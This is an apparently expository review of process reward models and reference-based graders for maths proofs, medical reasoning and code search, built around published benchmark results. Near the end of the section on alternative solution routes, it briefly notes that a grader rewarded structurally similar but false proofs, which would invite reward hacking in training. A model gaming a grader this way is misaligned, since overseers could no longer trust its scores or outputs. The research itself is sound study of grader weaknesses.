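Even a well-chosen reference can mislead if its label is wrong. This is a particular risk with the Math-Shepherd part of RetrievalPRM's pool, whose automatic labels can mark a wrong step "+" or a right one "-". Two later papers, *SCAN* (2025) and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), present methods intended to reduce such errors.

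A "+" from Math-Shepherd also doesn't show how many of the eight attempted completions succeeded. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) distinguishes this "hard" label from a "soft" one, which records the share of successes. One success in eight and eight in eight both give a "+", but their soft labels are 0.125 and 1. The difference matters because, according to *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), positive steps with very few successes act like reversed labels in training.

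A small calculation shows why. Suppose that right and wrong steps are equally common, and that the model reaches the answer 80% of the time from a right step and 20% of the time from a wrong one. The chance of exactly one success in eight is

$$8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2^7 \approx 0.0001 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^7 \approx 0.34$$

for right and wrong steps respectively. A "+" that rests on one success is therefore almost certainly wrong. A developer could keep the soft labels and leave such steps out of the pool. On hard problems, however, this would also remove good references. If the success rates are 30% and 5%, a step with one success still has about a 41% chance of being right.

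Searching for contrasting pairs makes label errors more harmful. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, two nearly identical correct steps will have different labels 18% of the time. A program that looks for similar steps with different labels would pick out these false contrasts. GUIDE faced less of this risk because experts had assigned its marks. For a verifier, PRM800K would be a safer source of contrasting pairs because people labelled its steps.

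Zhu and colleagues did not test RetrievalPRM with different pools, so how much a wrong label harms a verifier is unknown. Judges seem to use the labels, since examples without ratings and explanations had almost no effect in Song and colleagues' experiments. But an example's content can also have an effect of its own. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave language models similar past cases when they decided on requests under written rules. In all six Claude and GPT models, cases with no recorded outcome led to fewer approvals when their facts called for approval than when their facts called for denial, possibly because an ordinary request looks weak next to a strong one. Similarly, a flawless reference step could lead a verifier to give a correct but clumsy step a lower score, even while the reference's "+" label has the opposite effect.

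### Retrievers that recognise mathematics

Better search could reduce the number of misleading references. *SABER-Math* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 retrieval systems on 1,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, a system ranked 150 others, and a language model had judged which of these were most relevant in their ideas and methods. The measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the most relevant problems are in the top ten.

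TF-IDF, the method used in BoostStep, scored 0.412. BERT scored 0.357, though Sentence-BERT, which was developed from it, should do better because it is trained to compare sentences. The best system, trained on reasoning tasks, scored 0.741 but took almost two minutes per problem. A smaller system from the same family scored 0.710 in under two seconds. Even the best systems did worse in algebra and calculus, where more of the meaning is in the symbols.

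The comparison also suggests that verifiers could search using solutions as well as problem statements. The best system scored 0.638 with problem statements alone and 0.796 when both the query and the candidates included solutions. RetrievalPRM searches by problem statement alone, but a verifier always has a solution to check. With a strong retriever, adding that solution to the query could help find problems solved in the same way. However, that solution may be flawed, and the benchmark did not test flawed solutions.

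Training an embedding model on mathematics can improve one kind of search while making others worse. In *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026) collected 270 pairs of equivalent statements from different fields, such as one fact stated in terms of vector spaces and again in terms of module theory. Embedding models mostly grouped the statements by field. Training one model on formal and informal versions of the same theorems raised the share of statements whose equivalent it ranked first from 17.0% to 27.2%. But the model became worse at finding duplicate questions on a mathematics forum and theorems needed for a formal proof. Both of these tasks differ from finding a useful reference for a verifier.

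In *MathNet*, even the best embedding models ranked the equivalent version of an olympiad problem first only about 5% of the time. This figure exaggerates the weakness, because the collection contains several rewordings of each problem and only one counts as correct in each test. When the correct version was an easy rewording, Google's embedding model ranked it first in 11% of cases but in the top five in 91%. The exact order still matters when a prompt has room for only two or three references.

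Wen and colleagues also tested whether a better-matched example helps a model solve problems. Seven models attempted 35 olympiad problems with no example, with one that Google's embedding model had retrieved, or with one that an expert had chosen because its solution had a similar structure. The average scores in these three conditions were 61.9%, 66.5% and 67.3% when people graded the solutions, and 62.2%, 60.5% and 65.4% when language models did. The expert's examples raised the average under both kinds of grading. The retrieved examples raised it only under human grading, so it is unclear whether they helped at all. With 35 problems, the standard error for a single model is mostly between five and eight points.

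No one appears to have tried a maths-trained retriever in a verifier. A first test with RetrievalPRM would not require retraining. Researchers could replace Sentence-BERT, keep the same labelled problems, and measure the change on ProcessBench.

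## How much better is a reference solution to the same problem?

A reference solution gives the verifier the correct answer and the steps, which it would otherwise have to work out. With the solution to the problem about Tim's cable bill in its prompt, a verifier can reject an answer of $42 just by comparing it with the correct answer, $34, and then look for the first step where the two calculations differ.

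A reference solution should help most on problems that the verifier cannot solve itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 questions written by finance professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. Six language models answered the questions, experts marked the 1,200 responses, and five of the models then acted as judges. The next table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts when picking the correct one of two responses, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

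| Reference in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The expert's answer added 0.14 on questions GPT-4o could answer and 0.53 on those it could not. With experts' answers, even the small model Qwen 2.5 7B judged at least as well as GPT-4o did without them.

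Reference solutions are scarcest where they would help a verifier most. Each of the finance questions took about an hour to write, answer and check. A new problem may have no solution to look up, and a user who had one would have less need of a generator. Reference solutions are more practical for grading benchmarks and for training, because the problems are fixed in advance and a developer can collect solutions to them. They matter most for proofs and long explanations, since a simple program can often check a short final answer.

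### Solutions and marking schemes for competition proofs

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) compared a reference solution with a marking scheme. Its dataset, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each attempted every problem, and experts graded the 435 proofs on a scale from 0 to 7. When two experts graded the same proof, their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

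A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a non-real root, shows what a marking scheme adds to a reference solution. The reference solution gives only the argument. The marking scheme awards one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of the three main steps that follow. It limits a proof that stops after the first of those three steps to 3 points, and gives no credit for only stating theorems.

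Six language models graded the proofs with four kinds of context. The table shows their mean absolute error, the average distance in points between a model's score and the experts' score.

| Grader | No context | Solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
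| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The solution alone reduced the error by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and the marking scheme alone by 0.6 to 1.5. The scheme's benefit is well outside the 95% confidence intervals for all six graders. The solution's benefit is less certain for Gemini and DeepSeek-R1, because their intervals with and without the solution overlap.

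Of the six graders, only o3 had a lower error with both the reference solution and the marking scheme than with the marking scheme alone. The other five did better without the solution. But the intervals overlap for all six, including o3 (0.96 ± 0.12 with both, 1.07 ± 0.14 with the marking scheme alone) and, narrowly, GPT-4o (2.20 ± 0.20 and 1.83 ± 0.19), so these figures don't show a firm difference for any single grader. A paired comparison on the same proofs might settle whether there is one.

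Bias may explain why o3 is the exception. Bias is the average signed error, and a positive value means the grader is too generous. For o3 it was +0.92 with no context, +0.48 with the solution, −0.38 with the marking scheme and −0.01 with both. Adding the solution to the scheme made all six graders more generous, by 0.3 to 0.8 points, which cancelled o3's strictness. But Gemini and GPT-4o were already too generous with the scheme alone. Gemini's bias rose from +0.15 to +0.63, and GPT-4o's from +1.00 to +1.82.

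For selection, however, only the ranking matters. Ma and colleagues also used Kendall's correlation to measure how well each grader ranked the three proofs of each problem. Adding the solution to the scheme raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.38 to 0.48 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.53, although it also raised their errors. It made little difference for o3 and GPT-5, and slightly lowered the correlation for the other two. These figures are rough because there are only three proofs per problem.

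### How much of the benefit comes from sharing the experts' scheme?

The comparison favours marking schemes because the experts used the same ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each scheme from the problem and its reference solutions, and the experts then treated it as a guide. The scheme therefore indicates how many points the experts were likely to give for a partial result, which a model could not work out from the mathematics alone.

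To test this, Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution with a different scheme. Its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 with a new scheme that Gemini wrote from the same instructions, and to 1.20 with one that o3 wrote. Both are below its error of 1.33 with the solution alone, so the new schemes kept between a third and a half of the original scheme's extra benefit. The new Gemini scheme did not worsen o3's ranking of proofs (0.52 against 0.50), so the loss was mainly in agreement on the level of the scores.

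### Weak proofs and strong proofs

In more than 60% of cases, o3 scored a proof higher without context than with both the solution and the scheme. For proofs that the experts had given 0 to 2 points, o3's scores without context were 1.7 points too high on average. For proofs they had given 5 to 7, o3 gave 0.8 points more with the context than without it. The context thus lowered the scores of bad proofs and raised those of good ones, whereas reference steps had made RetrievalPRM reject more of both.

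Without context, o3 called one proof of a 2022 Putnam problem "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. With the solution and scheme, it found that a central inequality fails in some cases, and gave the proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs whose scores differed most with and without this context. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation concealed a basic logical error.

Whether o3 could solve the problem also mattered. On problems where its own proof had earned 2 points or less, it was too generous by 1.4 points without context. This fits GPT-4o's results on the finance questions and suggests that newer models, which can solve more olympiad problems, would gain less from references for these particular problems.

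The benefit carried over to proofs that two small models wrote for 36 problems. Although about 70% of these proofs deserved no points, o3 without context was off by 1.76 points on average. With both kinds of context, its average error was 0.49.

Ma and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection. For each of 29 problems, o3 wrote 16 proofs, and experts graded them all. The team's final system, ProofGrader, takes the median score from five runs of o3 with the solution and the marking scheme. The proofs it selected averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for a perfect selector and 2.48 for o3 when it could only call each proof correct or incorrect. Much of the gap between 2.48 and 4.14 comes from the finer scale, since a yes-or-no verdict cannot rank two proofs that both pass. But o3 also selected worse proofs when it used the 0 to 7 scale without the solution or marking scheme.

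### Turning known solutions into a rubric

ProofBench's schemes were ready before grading began. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, built a system that makes its own rubric, or marking scheme, from solutions posted on a mathematics forum. It has five steps, each a separate call to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. It sorts the known solutions into groups that use similar approaches.
2. It finds the group closest to the submitted proof.
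3. It breaks a solution from that group into its main ideas and the smaller steps that support them.
4. It divides seven points among the main ideas and writes rules for partial credit.
5. It looks for errors in the submitted proof, both directly and by looking for contradictions with the known solution, and then applies the rubric.

The system can save the results of steps 1, 3 and 4, so only matching and grading have to run again for each new proof.

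Mahdavi and colleagues tested RefGrader on two sets of proofs written by language models. One has 385 attempts at the 2025 IMO and USA olympiad problems from MathArena, a site that publishes human grades for such attempts. The other has 90 attempts by Gemini at problems shortlisted for earlier IMOs. In the table, rank correlation is Spearman's, which is 1 if the grader ranks all the proofs in the same order as the human graders.

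| Method | MathArena: error | MathArena: rank correlation | IMO shortlist: error | IMO shortlist: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no reference | 2.32 | 0.63 | 1.76 | 0.60 |
| Closest solution, no rubric | 2.27 | 0.72 | 1.58 | 0.71 |
| Closest solution and rubric | 1.49 | 0.75 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Same, with more points for harder ideas | 1.33 | 0.77 | 1.19 | 0.74 |

The errors in the first row are very large. A grader that gave every proof the average score would have been off by only 1.87 points on MathArena and 1.68 on the shortlist. Gemini ranked the proofs reasonably well, but it scored weak ones far too high and almost never gave less than 3 points.

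The solution alone gave most of the improvement in ranking, but most of the reduction in error came with the rubric. A developer who only needs to pick the best proof might therefore do nearly as well with a raw solution. A rubric is more useful when the size of the score matters, as it can when the score is used as a reward in training.

These results also partly address the doubt about ProofBench. The human graders here did not use RefGrader's rubrics, so the system could not gain from sharing their grading scheme. Adding the rubric still cut the error by 0.78 points on MathArena and 0.32 on the shortlist. Another version, which gave points for reaching particular intermediate results, did about as well as the version in the last row of the table, with errors of 1.26 and 1.20.

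Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain. Mahdavi and colleagues ran the single prompt several times and averaged the scores, but this did not consistently improve the results. The single prompt could already separate complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well. The references mainly helped with partial credit, so a verifier that only accepts or rejects whole proofs may benefit less.

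### Judging answers that have no single correct version

Many requests to a language model, such as for a summary, have no solution to check against, but a good response can still serve as a reference. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave judges an instruction and two responses, and counted how often the judges preferred the same response as human annotators. GPT-4o wrote the references, and eleven less capable open models acted as judges on five datasets.

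References raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1% when the prompt gave detailed instructions for using them. The instructions were for the judge to check facts against the reference, compare how closely each response matched it, and discourage content that went beyond it. Adding a reference to two older prompts that gave less guidance raised accuracy by only 1.7 and 2.3 points.

Weak judges gained most, as a selection of the results shows.

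| Judge | No reference (%) | With reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4o, with its own references | 86.8 | 87.6 |

GPT-4o's small gain is unsurprising, since its reference was its own response and added little new information. Shi and colleagues also gave several frontier models human-edited references, and all of them did better at judging a set of deliberately misleading response pairs. How much a reference helps therefore seems to depend on how much better it is than what the judge could write.

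*RAVEL* (2026), which tests judges of written text, also reports that removing the reference reduced the judges' agreement with people more than removing any other part of the prompt, including the rubric. In ProofBench, however, the marking scheme mattered more than the solution. This may be because a proof's score depends on agreed rules for partial credit, whereas a good sample text can show a judge most of what it needs to assess writing.

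Shi and colleagues then used references in training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote responses to 60,000 instructions for about 40 dollars. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate these responses. Each model then wrote five responses to every instruction and compared them in pairs, using DeepSeek-V3's response as the reference. Finally, it trained on its best and worst responses with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely.

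On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, the Llama model scored 53.9 after imitation alone, 67.5 after judging itself without references and 73.1 after judging itself with them. With a separately trained reward model as the judge, it scored 73.9. The Qwen model scored 65.1 without references, 70.0 with them and 66.8 with the reward model. On a second test, Arena-Hard, references added 4.9 points for Llama and 2.3 for Qwen, but the confidence intervals overlap. The gains were largest for coding and mathematics.

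References helped even when they came from the weaker GPT-4o-mini rather than a frontier model. With them, Llama scored 1.8 points higher on AlpacaEval and 16.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than it did without references in the judging stage. GPT-4 models judge both tests, however, so these scores reflect another language model's preferences and do not show that the responses became more accurate.

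### A valid solution that takes another route

A reference solution may lead a verifier to mistake a different method for an error. Someone could solve Tim's problem by adding the full prices of the three services to get 30 dollars, subtracting the 4-dollar discount to get 26, and subtracting that from 60. This gives the right answer, but a verifier looking for the line "20 × 0.8 = 16" will not find it.

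The simplest response is to tell the verifier that other methods are acceptable. Ma and colleagues compared a flexible prompt, which lets a grader match another valid approach to equivalent points in the grading scheme, with a strict one that penalises any deviation. The strict prompt raised o3's error from 0.96 to 1.10. It lowered the error for Gemini and o4-mini by about 0.1, apparently by offsetting their tendency to grade too generously. But it made all three graders worse at ranking proofs of the same problem, and Gemini's correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.48. This would be expected if strict grading sometimes penalised valid alternatives, although it could have other causes.

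Flexible instructions cannot fully make up for a narrow marking scheme. Experts who reviewed generated schemes noticed that partial credit usually followed the official solution. For one 2024 olympiad problem, the human organisers awarded points for the strength of the bound a student proved, whatever the method, while the generated schemes awarded points for particular steps of the official proof. A student who proved a weaker bound in another way would earn some points under the organisers' scheme but perhaps none under a generated one.

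Another reply is to supply several solutions. ProofBench's instructions for writing grading schemes call for a separate list of points for each known approach, and the grader counts only the list that gives the proof its highest score. RefGrader chooses the known solution closest to the submitted proof. Mahdavi and colleagues argue that this matters most for unfinished proofs, because a grader can't judge how far such a proof has got without knowing how its own approach could be completed.

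This only works if a known solution resembles the new one. RefGrader also treats a contradiction with the reference as proof of an error, which is risky if the two proofs use the same symbol for different things. The main results of both projects pool proofs that take familiar and unfamiliar approaches, so they do not show how often the graders undervalue an original proof.

Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which at least two of ProofGrader's five runs were off by two points or more. ProofGrader gave too little credit when it penalised a false start that the proof later abandoned, counted one flaw twice, or demanded justification for trivial steps. It is mildly reassuring that they don't list unfamiliar methods among the common causes. But they also found that ProofGrader gave high scores to proofs that resembled the marking scheme in structure but whose central claim was false. Rewarding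 such proofs in training would invite reward hacking.

### When the reference is wrong

Faulty references are common enough to matter. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in 15. An error in a reference solution can also spread to a marking scheme. ProofBench, for example, instructs the model that writes the scheme to treat the official solution as fully correct.

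To measure how much a wrong reference harms judging, Krumdick and colleagues edited expert answers to reach a wrong conclusion in the same style. They also tried using correct answers to other, randomly chosen questions as references. The next table shows the judges' agreement with human experts on questions that GPT-4o could answer.

| Reference | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
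| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Answer to a random other question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert answer edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

An irrelevant reference made little difference, but judges did worse with a subtly wrong reference than with none, mostly because they rejected correct responses. The irrelevant references were random answers, and Krumdick and colleagues did not choose them from questions similar to the one being judged, so this result is weak evidence about reference problems.

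Sometimes a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and graded the response correctly anyway. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026) studied this behaviour in 13 judges and treated it as a fault. They took short factual questions, replaced the reference with a false answer, and asked the judge to grade by the reference. The judge was supposed to mark a response correct if it matched the false answer and incorrect if it gave the true one.

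On science questions where the reference was a random false answer, GPT-4o's accuracy under this rule fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but a version that reasons before it answers fell only to 85.2%, and GPT-5 fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. The weaker judges mostly erred by rejecting responses that matched the false reference. GPT-5 almost always followed the rule, which is useful when the reference is right and the model's knowledge is out of date, but it would probably also accept a wrong answer that matched a faulty reference.

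The two experiments seem to conflict, since wrong references misled the judges in one but the judges often ignored them in the other. The kind of question may explain the difference. GPT-4o has already learned many scientific facts, and a random false answer can be absurd. The drop was usually smaller when the false answer was plausible, and almost vanished when the false answer was one the judge would have given anyway. A long finance answer with one altered step is much harder to recognise as wrong. Lee and colleagues did not test proofs, but a verifier is probably least able to spot a faulty reference on problems it cannot solve, where a correct one would help most.

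Krumdick and colleagues recommend that people check every reference. People need not write each one themselves, since the checked GPT-4o answers in the table did nearly as well as the experts' own, and the confidence intervals overlap. However, when a model judged with references it had written itself, its tendency to overrate its own responses increased.

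## What if the verifier retrieves documents or known algorithms instead?

A mathematics problem usually states everything a verifier needs to check a step. For example, the problem about Tim's cable bill gives the prices and the discount, so the verifier only has to check the arithmetic. But a step in a medical argument can depend on a fact that isn't in the question, so some medical verifiers retrieve textbooks and guidelines. One system for writing programs compares each step with a library of known algorithms.

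### A step that needs a fact

*Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. It concerns polyhydramnios, or too much amniotic fluid. The first four steps of a generated solution are sound. Step 5 then claims that posterior urethral valve, a membrane that blocks a male fetus's urethra, can cause it. According to a retrieved document, the valve causes a shortage of fluid, because the fetus's urine cannot flow out. With this document in its prompt, the verifier gave high scores up to step 4 and much lower ones from step 5. A PRM without documents scored steps 5 and 6 fairly high.

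A reference problem would probably not have helped here. Suppose the search had found a question about duodenal atresia, a blocked bowel, which does cause polyhydramnios. Its labelled solution would show the verifier how to check whether a proposed cause fits the amount of fluid, but not how a blocked urethra affects that amount. The verifier might wrongly infer that both blockages have the same effect.

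Worked solutions overlap a little with documents because they can also contain useful facts. For instance, the 7.8-minute problem in RetrievalPRM's prompt includes the rule that a minute has 60 seconds. But documents have no correctness labels, so the verifier cannot learn from them how strictly to judge.

Factual errors seem harder to catch without documents. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of error in medical solutions, had physicians review the labels, and trained a PRM on some of the solutions without retrieval. On the remaining solutions, the PRM caught 97.5% of the steps with altered numbers but only 67.2% of those with a false medical fact.

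### How Med-PRM uses documents

Med-PRM searches with the question and one candidate solution as its query. It fetches 100 passages from each of four collections: clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls, and texts on rare diseases. A second model reranks the 400 passages and keeps the best 32, and the prompt includes as many of these as fit into 3,072 tokens. The verifier then scores every step from its logits for "+" and "-", as RetrievalPRM does. Unlike RetrievalPRM, which looks up new reference steps for each step it judges, Med-PRM uses the same passages for the whole solution. If a solution names an unusual condition as the cause and the query did not mention it, the passages may not cover it.

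To label steps for training, Yun and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the passages, the question, the correct answer and a generated solution, and had it mark each step 1 or 0. This cost about 20 dollars. On 180 steps from six questions, the correlation between its labels and expert judgments was 0.74 for easy questions and 0.71 for hard ones. The correlations were 0.70 and 0.31 for Math-Shepherd's method, which labels steps by sampling continuations and often rejects good steps on hard problems. Gemini's advantage may not come from the documents, though, because it labeled each step directly and was also given the correct answer.

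The verifier is a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows its effect on MedQA accuracy with 64 candidate solutions per question. "Best-of-64" picks the solution whose lowest step score is highest. The weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

| Generator | Average single solution | Majority vote | Best-of-64 | Weighted vote |
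|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8 | 74.9 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| UltraMedical-8B | 67.5 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 79.9 |
| Meerkat-8B | 66.7 | 76.0 | 80.0 | 80.4 |

Most of the gain over a single solution comes from majority voting, which needs no verifier. Weighting the votes by the verifier's scores adds another three to four points. Larger models already contain more of the facts. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 94.0% in the same paper, so documents may help less when the verifier is built on a model that strong.

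### How much do the documents contribute?

Yun and colleagues also trained Med-PRM without retrieval. This version did better than PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd-style labels, and adding retrieval improved it further. They plot this comparison but give no numbers for the version without retrieval. Across seven medical benchmarks, with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, the full Med-PRM averaged 72.4% in best-of-64 selection, compared with 69.0% for the better of the two PRMs with Math-Shepherd-style labels. Only part of this 3.4-point gap comes from the documents, and the rest comes from the change of labelling method.

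The version without retrieval also seems to differ in two ways. Gemini had no documents when it labelled the training steps, and the verifier had none when it scored new ones. The gain from retrieval could therefore come from better training labels, better information when scoring, or both. A developer would want to know which, because documents used only for labelling would add nothing to the cost of running the verifier.

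When Zheng, Wang and colleagues tested the released Med-PRM on their planted errors, it flagged 83.8% of the wrong steps but accepted only 39.9% of the correct ones. If Med-PRM ran without the documents it had learned to read, that could explain some of this strictness. Their own PRM flagged 75.7% of the wrong steps and accepted 95.2% of the correct ones, but it had been trained on the same kinds of planted error.

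Although Med-PRM is too strict about single steps, it appears to be better than the other PRM at choosing between whole solutions. With 64 solutions per question from Llama-3.1-8B, weighting the vote by Med-PRM's scores raised MedQA accuracy by 3.4 points, from 74.9% to 78.2%. Weighting by the other PRM's scores raised it by 1.0 point, from 75.1% to 76.1%. The two experiments used different samples, but their starting accuracies were almost the same.

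### Checking a solution while it is being written

Med-PRM scores finished solutions. *Process Reward Agents for Steering Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning* (Sohn, Sternal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a verifier that scores each step as soon as the generator writes it. This verifier, called a Process Reward Agent (PRA), is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The procedure is a beam search. The program keeps four partial solutions, and the generator proposes 16 possible next steps for each. PRA scores all 64 candidates. The program adds each score to the total for that partial solution and keeps the four candidates with the highest totals. If the first four steps of the polyhydramnios solution had scored 0.9 each, a fifth step that scored 0.1 would bring the total to 3.7. A competing solution with a sound fifth step would total about 4.5. The program would probably drop the faulty solution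 before it produced an answer.

When solutions differ in length, choosing the one with the highest total step score can favour a longer solution over a sounder one. For example, six steps scored at 0.8 add up to 4.8, while five scored at 0.9 add up to 4.5.

In the main experiments, PRA searches before judging each step, using the question and the last two steps as its query, so the search is specific to the step, unlike Med-PRM's. The prompt can hold up to 64 documents, which the generator does not receive. The next table shows accuracy on MedQA for five generators. PRA was trained on solutions from only one of them, Qwen3-4B.

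| Generator | Single solution | Majority vote of 64 | With PRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.4 | 31.9 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.2 | 44.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.0 | 66.2 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.7 | 74.8 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0 | 75.1 | 82.3 |

PRA also outperformed a method that gave the documents to the generator, Qwen3-4B, and took a majority vote over its answers. That method scored 76.7%. Across MedQA and six other medical benchmarks, PRA averaged 72.1% and the other method averaged 66.9%. The gain was large on some benchmarks but only 0.4 points on the medical questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test.

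The results on unfamiliar generators are encouraging, because RetrievalPRM was designed to use retrieval partly to handle a change of generator. But Sohn and colleagues did not run PRA without documents on these generators, so the transfer may come from PRA's training rather than from the documents. The smallest model's large gain of 25.7 points also partly reflects how well PRA can answer the questions itself. That model scores little better than guessing, but its many attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right option, which PRA can then pick using its own knowledge and the documents.

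### What training, documents and timing each add

Sohn and colleagues also gave documents to an untrained verifier, whereas the RetrievalPRM experiments did not test an untrained verifier with references. With Qwen3-4B as the generator and an untrained copy as the verifier, beam search scored 74.4% on MedQA without documents and 76.7% with them. This 2.3-point gain is uncertain because the test has 1,273 questions, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.3 points if the two results are independent. Training the verifier added a further 5.2 points. There is no result for a trained verifier without documents, so it is unclear whether training makes the documents more useful or would have helped as much without them.

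The timing of the scoring mattered nearly as much as training. When the trained PRA scored only finished solutions, accuracy ranged from 74.3% to 77.6%, depending on how the program combined the step scores. Using the scores during generation raised accuracy to 81.9%. If the same holds in mathematics, a modest improvement in judging steps could have a larger effect in a search than in best-of-N selection.

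### Deciding when to search

Searching at every step can take about 500 searches for an eight-step solution, because each of the 64 candidates needs its own query at each step. Sohn and colleagues therefore trained another version of PRA to predict both whether a step is correct and whether judging it requires documents.

The training labels for this prediction come from a much larger Qwen model, which judged each step twice, with and without the documents. For each judgment, Sohn and colleagues took the gap between the log-probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect", and then measured how far the documents moved it:

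$$m = \log p(\text{correct}) - \log p(\text{incorrect}), \qquad \Delta m = m_{\text{without}} - m_{\text{with}}$$

They labelled a step as needing a search if the size of Δ*m* was above the median for all training steps, so half of the steps got this label regardless of how many really needed a search.

The measure captures changes in confidence, which do not always change the verdict. If documents raise the probability of "correct" for one step from 0.95 to 0.99, the gap moves by 1.65. If they lower it for another step from 0.6 to 0.4, the gap moves by only 0.81, although the verdict flips. With a threshold of 1, only the first step would count as needing a search.

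The larger model was also given the correct answer both times. It could reject many wrong steps from the answer alone, which left little for the documents to add. This may be why the documents changed its judgments less in solutions that ended in a wrong answer. PRA is not given the answer when it scores a new solution, so these labels could teach it to skip searches for errors that it cannot detect without searching.

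Sohn and colleagues varied how readily PRA searched and found that its accuracy on MedQA generally fell when it searched less. But at some settings, searching less matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of searching more. They report the trade-off only as a graph and do not measure the time or money saved.

The fraction of compute saved is also smaller than the fraction of searches skipped, because PRA first reads each step without documents to decide whether to search. If it does search, it has to judge the step again with the documents in its prompt. Suppose the short first reading takes a tenth as much compute as a search and a second reading together. Searching for half of the steps would then take 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 times as much compute as searching for all of them without a first reading.

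### Using similarity as the score

In Med-PRM and PRA, a language model reads the retrieved text and forms a judgment. *RPM-MCTS* (Lin, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), which writes programs, instead scores a proposed step by how closely it resembles steps in known correct solutions, without using a trained PRM.

The knowledge base comes from 11,038 solved programming problems. Claude Sonnet 3.7 turned each correct program into a list of steps in plain language, 82,923 in all. The base stores each problem with its first step, then with its first two steps, and so on. For a new step, the program embeds the current problem together with the solution so far, and compares the result *u* with every stored entry *k*:

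$$K = \max\Bigl(0,\ \max_{k}\cos(u,k)\Bigr)$$

The similarity of the closest match is the score, with negative values raised to zero.

This score guides a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of alternative steps. In each round, the program follows the most promising branch, proposes new steps, has the generator complete the solution and write the code, and runs the code on test cases. To choose a branch, it compares

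$$Q + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{1+n}} + 0.5K$$

for each available step. *Q* is the step's average value so far, based on the share of tests passed and a language model's rating. The middle term favours steps that the search has seldom tried, where *N* counts visits to the preceding step and *n* visits to this one.

The knowledge base contains only correct solutions, so *K* cannot detect a known mistake. For example, to fit as many non-overlapping meetings as possible into one room, a program can sort them by finishing time and take each one that fits. Sorting them by starting time does not work, but the two steps differ by only one word and would probably get similar scores. Lin, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the search can retrieve cases with similar text but different logic.

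The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over all 1,142 test problems and over the two hardest sets.

| Generator | No search | Search without knowledge base | Full system | Hardest sets, without knowledge base | Hardest sets, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 31.5 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.6 | 71.3 | 72.3 | 43.3 | 48.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.3 | 76.2 | 78.1 | 60.3 | 63.7 |

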